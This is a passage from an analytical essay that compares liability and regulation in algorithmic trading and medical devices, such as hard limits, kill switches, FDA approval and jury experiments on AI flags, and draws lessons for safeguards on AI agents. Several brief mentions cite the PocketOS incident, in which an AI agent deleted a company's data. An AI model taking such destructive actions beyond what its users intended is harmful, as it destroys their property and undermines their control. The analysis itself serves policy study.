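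The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than its trading loss. This was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority. The fines came two years after Citigroup added the missing block, so they cannot explain that repair. The fines may lead other firms to act sooner on their auditors' findings.

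### What the European rules require, and what they add for AI

RTS 6 sets out the EU's main technical rules for algorithmic trading. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how firms and national supervisors should apply them. Several of the requirements and expectations address weaknesses that Knight or Citigroup had.

| Requirement or expectation | Weakness it addresses |
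|---|---|
| Automatic limits on price, order size, number of messages and repeated execution | Knight's router could send orders without limit |
| A running total of the smaller orders, compared with the original order | Power Peg did not stop when it had filled an order |
| Hard blocks that a trader cannot override alone | Citigroup's trader could dismiss most warnings |
| Real-time monitoring by the trader and by independent risk staff | Citigroup's monitoring staff did not escalate the alerts |
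| A kill function to stop trading | Knight had no procedure for halting its router |
| A yearly self-assessment, with a report | Knight's reviews did not consider which controls were missing |

ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not treat them as a substitute for hard ones. It suggests making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to enter the order again. It also suggests that the system alert monitoring staff when an order triggers several soft blocks. With these measures, human approval would require more than a click, but each false stop would also take more work to resolve.

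Compliance remains uneven. When ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls on orders before they reach the market in 2024, most firms had them, but ESMA found that practices often diverged and were "not always robust." The briefing, which ESMA (2026) describes as nonbinding, is meant to reduce those differences.

The EU AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. This leaves the trading rules as the main source of control, although they do not mention AI specifically. Under ESMA's guidance, supervisors should check whether firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their trading decisions and consider the risks of AI-generated signals when they set their limits.

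ESMA also warns that small adjustments to an AI model can add up to a major untested change. A firm that tests only its large updates could miss this. Automatic order limits would still offer some protection, because they can reject an oversized order whether or not anyone can explain why the model produced it.

A firm cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve each order if a program chose the price, timing or size. It also cannot shift its responsibility to a supplier by buying the algorithm, and it must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. The same approach would keep a deployer responsible for its AI agent's actions and ensure that the deployer could stop the agent.

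### Separating the effect of regulation from that of liability

Knight and Citigroup were regulated and also stood to lose their own money, so their cases cannot show how much each mattered. The introduction of the market access rule provides better evidence. Its last provisions took effect on November 30, 2011, and brokers had to check customers' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them to the market. Brokers were legally responsible for those orders before and after that date, so a sudden change in their behavior would probably be due to the new requirement.

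*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. If all brokers had already been making these checks, the rule should not have slowed orders, so legal responsibility alone had evidently not persuaded every broker to make them.

The study covered 120 stocks over four months. *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* reports that the share of trades that took more than 900 microseconds to respond to a new best price rose by 2.5 percentage points. The study also found that trading became cheaper. It found no similar effect around the same date a year later, and Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States did not show the same improvement. Both checks make it less likely that the season or a wider market trend caused the change.

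Some customers lost speed under the rule, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trading costs fell because firms that quote prices had more time to update them before faster traders could take advantage of the old ones. Critics had expected the rule to do harm, and in Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated*, Adam Afshar, the head of an AI-based trading firm, predicted a two-tier market in which brokers would trade faster than their customers. The reason costs fell is specific to trading, so a company that slows down an agent that pays its invoices should not expect its own costs to fall in the same way.

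The study shows that regulation changed what brokers did, but it does not show how many accidents the regulation prevented, because the researchers measured trading speed and costs and did not count mistaken orders.

Competition may explain why liability had not been enough. Suppose the firm in the running example pays for all the harm and already has review. Adding control would cost $600,000 and save it $960,000 in damages, a gain of $360,000. But if customers who dislike delays then moved to rivals without control, the firm would lose $400,000 in profits and end up $40,000 worse off. If a regulator required all the rivals to add control too, those customers would have no faster firm to go to, and the firm would keep the $360,000 gain.

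Society would gain the same $360,000 for each such firm, because profits that move between firms are not a loss to society. Direct regulation can therefore improve on strict liability even when firms pay for all the harm they cause. The same problem could arise with AI agents if customers choose the agent that interrupts them least.

Firms can also learn from regulation about precautions they have overlooked, which matters when they underestimate their risk. At Knight, however, staff concluded that the firm's existing controls were good enough, even though the market access rule required it to block mistaken orders immediately before they reached the market. They might have changed their minds if a regulator had tested the router.

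In both cases the penalty came only after an accident, so it worked much like extra damages. Knight's penalty added 2.6% to the cost of its accident, while Citigroup's fines more than doubled the cost of its error. Neither would have much effect on a firm that did not expect the accident. Someone judging a proposed rule for AI agents should therefore ask whether a regulator will test firms' controls in advance or only punish firms afterward.

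### Which trading controls would work for AI agents

The comparison with trading works best for harm that happens fast and can be measured in numbers. A company whose agent makes payments can cap the size of each payment, the total per day and the number per hour, and can reject apparent duplicates. It needs a cap on the daily total because an agent could otherwise make 20 payments of $5,000 instead of one of $100,000. ESMA warns about the same problem when a program splits an order into smaller ones.

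The company should apply these limits at the last point before an action takes effect. Knight's earlier checks could not catch an error that began in the router. Agents often have several ways to do the same thing, as the PocketOS deletion showed, so a limit has to cover all of them. Numerical limits are cheap and easy to test, so a court applying the Hand formula would often expect a firm to have them even without a regulation like Rule 15c3-5.

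The comparison with automated trading is much weaker for actions whose harm is hard to define in advance. A broker's system can check an order against the current market price, but an email has no similar benchmark. A message that sends a client's file to the wrong person may look exactly like one that sends it to the right person. A single valid command deleted PocketOS's data, so a limit on the number of commands would not have stopped it, and whether the command was a mistake depended on what the user wanted.

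Fraud and manipulation in trading are also hard to define because they can depend on a trader's intentions, and regulators let firms look for them after the trades. Later review does not help much with a leaked file, and the trading rules contain no ready-made filter for harm that is fast, irreversible and hard to define.

The trading rules do suggest a partial alternative, which is to limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize its mistakes. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders for securities that a customer is not allowed to trade, whatever their size. A company could similarly allow a coding agent to delete data only in a test environment. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the provider had enforced the restriction on every access key. For actions that an agent sometimes needs to take with real data, the company would still need a delay or careful human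 approval.

Companies that use AI agents may also have less reason to be careful than trading firms do. Knight and Citigroup lost their own money, whereas a company whose agent leaks customers' files may pay for only a small part of the harm. If trading firms overlooked cheap controls that would have protected their own money, companies that use agents may well overlook controls that mainly protect other people.

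Regulators would also find it harder to apply a rule like 15c3-5 to AI agents. Brokers must register, and their customers' orders reach an exchange through them. But any company can use an AI agent, and the agent's actions may pass through dozens of services. A regulator could require banks to limit payments and cloud providers to limit deletions, but a cloud provider sees only the command to delete a database and usually cannot tell whether the agent's user asked for it.

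## Checking the prediction against medical devices

Unlike a faulty trading program, a faulty medical device mainly harms people outside the firm, so its manufacturer's financial incentive to prevent errors depends much more on lawsuits. American law protects some device manufacturers, but not others, from most of these lawsuits, which allows a comparison between the two groups that isn't possible in trading.

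### Approval, injury reports and control inside the device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in two stages. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes how the first stage varies with risk. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. A Class II device, such as an X-ray machine, usually needs only clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need neither.

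Approval costs much more than clearance. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies that put the average cost at $75 million for approval and $24 million for clearance. Between 1995 and 2020, manufacturers filed 888 new applications for approval and 86,856 for clearance, so only about one in a hundred applications took the stricter approval route.

The second stage begins once the device is on sale. Manufacturers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and if a pattern appears, they may have to recall the device. Galasso and Luo counted 10.7 million reports in the FDA's main public database from 1997 to 2020. About 35% involved serious injuries and 1.5% deaths. The rest, more than 60%, were malfunctions that caused no death or serious injury. Few companies that use AI agents must report such near misses to anyone.

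The FDA examines a device's design before sale, and injury reports arrive after the harm, so neither provides real-time control over each dose or shock the device delivers. Only a limit built into the device, or a person watching it, can stop a bad action while the device is running. Approval can still lead a manufacturer to build in such a limit, and injury reports can show that the limit needs repair.

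### Lohr, Riegel and the value of approval in court

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued after the failure of a pacemaker part led to emergency surgery. Medtronic argued that federal device law blocked the patient's state-law claims, but the Supreme Court let them proceed. The FDA had cleared the part as equivalent to older ones, without fully approving it or establishing that it was safe.

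*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with full premarket approval that burst during a heart procedure after the doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held, by eight votes to one, that the 1976 device statute barred claims that challenged an approved device's safety. According to the opinion, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for approval, compared with 20 hours for clearance.

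According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling blocks claims for strict liability and for negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labeling only if they would add to or differ from the FDA's requirements. A patient can still sue a manufacturer for breaking those requirements, for example by building a device that departs from the approved design.

Premarket approval therefore resembles the safe harbors in AI law, except that an expert agency examines the product before the protection begins. But the protection can continue even after regulators and manufacturers learn more about the product's flaws. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes a suit over a device with a short-circuit problem. The FDA had since approved a corrected version, but the court held that the manufacturer could keep selling the original until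 the FDA withdrew approval of it.

Suppose the running example were an approved device with real-time control, and its manufacturer discovered a fix that cost $100,000 a year and prevented five of the ten remaining errors. The fix would prevent $200,000 of harm, so a manufacturer that paid for more than half of the harm would adopt it. A manufacturer protected by *Riegel* would save no damages by adopting it, so it would need some other reason, such as pressure from hospitals or the FDA.

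Protection from lawsuits can also weaken the incentive to report injuries. Courts disagree about whether patients can sue a manufacturer for failing to tell the FDA about them. A federal appeals court allowed such a claim in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), but Drug and Device Law Blog cites a 2021 decision that found no duty under Massachusetts law to report to the FDA. Where patients cannot sue over missing reports, manufacturers face only FDA enforcement.

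### What happened when manufacturers lost their protection

Rogers compared devices that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar devices that stayed in their class or moved at another time. Courts gave many Class II devices substantial protection from lawsuits in the 1990s, so *Lohr* did not divide the two groups as cleanly in practice as on paper. When a device moved from Class II to Class I, it no longer needed the FDA's premarket check, but its manufacturer lost that protection.

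| Change | FDA's check before sale | Exposure to lawsuits | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Lighter | Little change | No consistent change |
| Class II to Class I, earlier cases | Ended | Rose | Hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% |
| Class II to Class I, 2015 | Ended | Little change, because protection had already gone | No detectable improvement |

The 2015 case is the most informative, because removing the check without increasing liability did not make devices safer. Large firms became more than 150% more likely to file at least one patent that emphasized safety, while small firms responded less. This difference also fits the prediction for judgment-proof firms, and the share of lawsuits against small firms that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after the change.

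The fall in reported injuries may have other explanations. Doctors may have used the devices less, although Rogers found a similar decline after adjusting for use in 15 device types with suitable data. Manufacturers might also have reported a smaller share of injuries once the FDA took less interest in their products. Rogers considers this unlikely because the FDA enforces reporting strictly and because injuries did not fall in 2015. New competitors also entered the market, which could have improved safety even without liability.

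On balance, this is good evidence that liability makes solvent manufacturers take more care. It is weaker evidence about how they divide their budgets between control and review, because patents mostly record features built into a product, which are durable precautions. Hiring more people to study complaints would not appear in a firm's patents.

Older types of device also had better safety records after the FDA relaxed its rules. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II made injuries more severe only if it had been in use for less than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. By those ages, manufacturers and regulators knew how the devices failed.

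### Redesigns that waited for lawsuits to end

Galasso and Luo studied how lawsuits affected new products at 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They focused on large groups of federal cases, in which hundreds or thousands of patients sue over the same device. In a year without such lawsuits, a company had about a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in the product categories involved. While the lawsuits lasted, typically about seven years, that annual chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%.

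Competitors in the same category also introduced fewer products, though their decline was about half as large. Galasso and Luo found no decline in the companies' other product lines, and new products recovered from around the second year after the lawsuits ended. After *Riegel*, lawsuits over approved devices fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk cleared devices, and a check based on this change also showed that litigation reduced new products.

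Firms probably delayed partly because they feared that a fix would look like an admission. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, and the recovery came when the lawsuits ended, however long they had lasted. Distracted managers and uncertainty about future safety standards may also have contributed.

During the lawsuits, the companies became more likely to patent safety-related inventions, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of injury and death. The injury figures are only suggestive without data on how many patients used each device. But together with the patents, they suggest that lawsuits led companies to develop better safeguards and also to wait before selling them.

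A developer facing lawsuits over an AI agent could have the same reason to wait. But the developer can add a confirmation step in days, and if it has to keep running the agent for existing customers in the meantime, every week of delay adds claims. A long delay would make more sense for an expensive redesign than for a software patch.

### Injury reports that lawyers could not see

In 1999, the FDA began letting manufacturers of certain devices file quarterly summaries instead of a separate report for each event. The program eventually covered 102 types of device and 5.8 million reports, including reports of injuries. None of these reports appeared in the public database while the program ran. Kaiser Health News exposed the program in March 2019, and the FDA ended it that June.

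Galasso and Luo compared public and hidden reports on medical devices to test whether publicity leads to lawsuits. Patients were more likely to sue when a company's device had a larger number of public reports. Hidden reports had no such effect. Lawyers search the public database for products that may have injured many people and then advertise for clients.

This supports Arlen's concern that looking for errors can increase what firms pay for them. It also shows a gap in the popular remedy of keeping incident reports out of evidence. Federal law generally does this for manufacturers' mandatory injury reports in civil lawsuits, but a lawyer can use a report to find a client and then prove the case with other evidence. A law that kept AI incident reports out of court but published them would still increase the share of harm that firms pay for.

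Galasso and Luo found little sign that companies used the program to hide their worst problems. Devices with more serious injuries had fewer hidden reports, partly because the rules excluded deaths and some injuries from the summaries. People in the industry told them that companies used the program mainly to save work. These reports were compulsory, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect of publicity on honesty. A company might behave differently if it could choose whether to look for problems.

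### A supplier that stopped selling and scanners that gained alarms

Lawsuits can also change the behavior of firms that did not make the device. When a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares inventions before and after this sudden increase in suppliers' liability risk. Innovation fell substantially in medical implants but not in polymers.

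Large suppliers withdrew from the implant market because their possible liability far exceeded their profits there. Implant companies, including those whose products had hurt nobody, then lacked materials. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from this liability.

The case supports the earlier point that liability should fall on a firm that can install a safeguard. DuPont could not redesign the jaw implant, so its most effective precaution was to stop selling. A company that provides a cheap software component for AI agents might stop selling too if courts made it pay for whatever the agents did with it.

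A different accident led to better controls. In 2009 the FDA announced that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the intended radiation dose during CT brain scans. The errors had continued for 18 months, and the hospital investigated after a patient lost hair. In a separate study, Galasso and Luo found that media coverage of CT accidents increased innovation throughout the industry, particularly in features that reduced radiation risk.

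In 2010, scanner manufacturers agreed on a standard for warnings that appear before a scan if its planned dose exceeds a set level. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) calls such features risk-mitigating technologies, a category that also includes syringes with retractable needles. The hospital didn't need a lawsuit to discover the hair loss, and the news affected what hospitals wanted to buy. Manufacturers can respond to customers as well as to courts.

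### How an automated insulin pump combines its safeguards

An automated insulin pump acts without waiting for a person, so it is one of the closest medical counterparts to an AI agent. Tandem's Control-IQ system, which the FDA authorized in December 2019, receives a glucose reading every five minutes from a sensor on the user's body. It predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the flow of insulin.

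The first safeguard is a set of built-in limits. If the software predicts that glucose will fall below 70 milligrams per deciliter, it stops the background flow of insulin. It also limits how much insulin it can deliver over two hours, much as a daily cap limits an agent that makes payments. If the sensor stops sending readings for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the user's preset schedule instead of shutting down, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after a few hours without insulin.

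Alarms are the second safeguard. A user can't remove injected insulin, but it acts over several hours, so a user who hears an alarm can eat sugar to counteract it. In the earlier formula, the alarm keeps *a* low by warning the user before most of the harm has happened. Alarms are less reliable than the limits because they depend on the user waking up.

The pump also keeps logs. FDA rules for pumps that take commands from separate software require a record of each dose, command, alarm, malfunction and lost connection. The record can show whether the software, the sensor or the user caused an overdose, which matters to engineers and to a court dividing liability among several companies.

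Recalls deal with problems that the other safeguards miss. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted. The app's constant communication with the pump drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down early and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April, the FDA had received reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. A dose limit could not have prevented this, because the problem was a drained battery. Tandem fixed the app with an update, and users who installed it did not have to return their pumps.

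Tandem's Control-IQ entered the market as a Class II device, so *Lohr* leaves the company open to most lawsuits. *Riegel* protects Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an automated pump with full premarket approval since 2016. Both devices have automatic limits and alarms. Lawsuits are evidently not the only reason companies build these safeguards, since the FDA examines them and patients would be unlikely to wear a pump without them.

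### The FDA's policy on AI devices

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before significantly changing a device. This is awkward for AI software because developers may want to retrain it whenever they get better data. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorize planned changes in advance, and the agency reissued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

What the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application. If a retrained model fails the planned tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, so the faulty version does not reach patients.

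Tests before release cannot show how a model will perform in every hospital. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering the whole life of AI devices, including plans for monitoring their performance in use. That September it asked the public how to detect a decline in performance, for example when a hospital's patients change. Its revised quality rules, in force since February 2, 2026, adopt an international standard that requires manufacturers to collect feedback from use and consider it when they assess risks.

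Monitoring of this kind is after-the-fact review. It might reveal that a program has begun to miss more strokes at one hospital, but it would not stop the program from missing the next one. Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, so their manufacturers can usually still be sued and have a financial reason to act on what they find.

Some software avoids device regulation because a clinician can check it. Under a 2016 statute, a program that gives recommendations to a health professional is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently examine the basis for each recommendation. Programs that analyze medical images do not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that somewhat relaxed the agency's approach, including for some programs that offer only one recommendation.

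This gives developers a reason to build software that advises a doctor instead of acting alone. The doctor's check is useful if the doctor has time to make it. If not, the developer has avoided regulation by relying on a safeguard that is in the product's description but mostly missing in practice.

### Doctors who use a device before it becomes customary

Courts judge a doctor who uses a new device by a negligence standard that developed around older devices. Greenberg (2009), in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices*, explains that many states judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, while almost half ask what is reasonable given current medical knowledge. If few doctors use a device yet, a court that reads custom narrowly could consider its use negligent after a bad result. A doctor who waits too long to adopt a device can also be negligent, as a tugboat owner was in *The T.J.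 Hooper*. One court held a hospital liable for failing to use a device that continuously measures a patient's blood oxygen.

Greenberg found very few appellate decisions that directly addressed injuries from new medical technology, and no special rule for them. He thinks this uncertainty could discourage doctors from adopting devices that would help patients, though he had no good data on how much doctors feared lawsuits. A subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, which sells devices, funded the paper. The paper proposes that courts treat careful early adoption as reasonable, which would benefit such companies, but also patients when a new device is safer than the old one.

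He suggests that doctors protect themselves by studying the evidence for a device, getting trained, considering each patient's risks and obtaining informed consent. Training and attention to the individual patient can prevent an error. A consent form is valuable because it lets a patient refuse a risk, but it will not stop a device from malfunctioning. Consent is also the easiest of these steps to prove in court.

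Hospitals have a similar choice. Greenberg cites a 1991 Pennsylvania case that gave hospitals four duties: to maintain safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee their work, and adopt and enforce policies on the quality of care. The duty of oversight could lead a hospital to require a trained doctor's approval before a new device acts. The duty to have policies could lead it to write a manual, whose existence is easier to prove in court than careful oversight.

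### Mock jurors and radiologists who disagree with an AI

Recent experiments show how an AI's opinion could affect a doctor's liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented cases. A radiologist missed bleeding in the brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other. The researchers randomly varied whether the story mentioned an AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

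Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a blog post from AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports that about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. An AI that made the same mistake did not significantly help the radiologist compared with no AI at all, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

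That gives hospitals a reason to avoid an AI that flags problems, or at least not to keep its flags. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the image. A better response may be to measure false alarms. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists less severely when they knew the AI's error rates. A radiologist who rejects a flag looks less careless if many of the AI's flags are wrong.

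A second experiment varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already there. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterward.

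The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants gave credit for a second look that did not help the patient. If damages were $1 million and real juries decided in the same proportions, the second look would save an average of about $220,000 per lawsuit. If one flagged scan in 10,000 led to such a lawsuit, a hospital could justify spending up to $22 on each second look, even if it never caught a bleed.

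A second look probably catches some errors, and reading the scan first may also help the radiologist form an independent opinion. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy, so a hospital should test its own workflow with scans whose diagnosis it already knows. Otherwise it may pay for second looks that are only cursory. AJMC (2026) also stresses careful documentation, which could record a radiologist's real reason for disagreeing or become a formality.

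Doctors may find it safer to follow the AI. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which participants judged a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose. They judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the AI's advice, especially when it recommended standard care, even if the advice was wrong and harmed the patient. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a similar concern about pressure on radiologists not to disagree with an AI. A doctor who always gives in to that pressure adds no control, because the outcome is the same as if the AI had acted alone.

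The participants in these experiments read short stories individually, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. The effects may therefore differ in size in a courtroom, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But hospitals and their insurers have to decide how to organize the work before many real cases exist, so the experiments could influence those decisions.

### Which lessons from devices apply to AI agents

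The insulin pump's limits, like trading controls, are a good model for agents whose actions have a measurable size. The pump also shows that shutting down can be harmful. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so its developer needs to decide in advance what the agent should do if it can't continue normally.

Rogers' results support holding agent developers liable, particularly those with enough money to pay. But device injuries are often serious enough for a patient to hire a lawyer, and lawyers can combine thousands of similar claims. In product categories with active lawsuits, Galasso and Luo counted an average of 913 new cases a year for each company. When an agent's errors are too small to attract lawsuits, liability would affect its developer much less than it affected device companies.

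The age of the technology is another reason for caution. Rogers found that lighter regulation had the best results among devices that had been in use for decades. Companies have used AI agents widely for only a few years, and developers replace the underlying models every few months. If the same pattern holds for agents, testing before release is more valuable for them than for ventilator tubing, and courts alone are a weaker substitute for it.

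Premarket approval would be hard to copy for general-purpose AI agents. The FDA judges whether a device is safe for a stated use, such as delivering insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, but a general-purpose agent may both pay invoices and edit code, with different permissions at each company. A regulator could more easily approve an agent for one task with fixed permissions, and a plan for pre-authorized changes would let the developer update the model without reapplying each time. If approval also protected the developer from lawsuits, that protection should end if the developer doesn't adopt a better safeguard within a reasonable time after it becomes available.

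The jury experiments apply less directly because the radiologist makes the decision and the AI only gives an opinion, whereas most AI agents act themselves and a person may check what they do. The closest match is a company that uses a second AI to flag its agent's suspicious actions and lets an employee overrule the flags. If jurors react as they did to the radiologists, an overruled warning will be damaging evidence, as it would have been for the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings. The company could respond by preventing any one employee from overruling serious flags, or by making the second AI less sensitive so that fewer warnings are on record. Only the first change makes the agent safer, unless most of the warnings were false.
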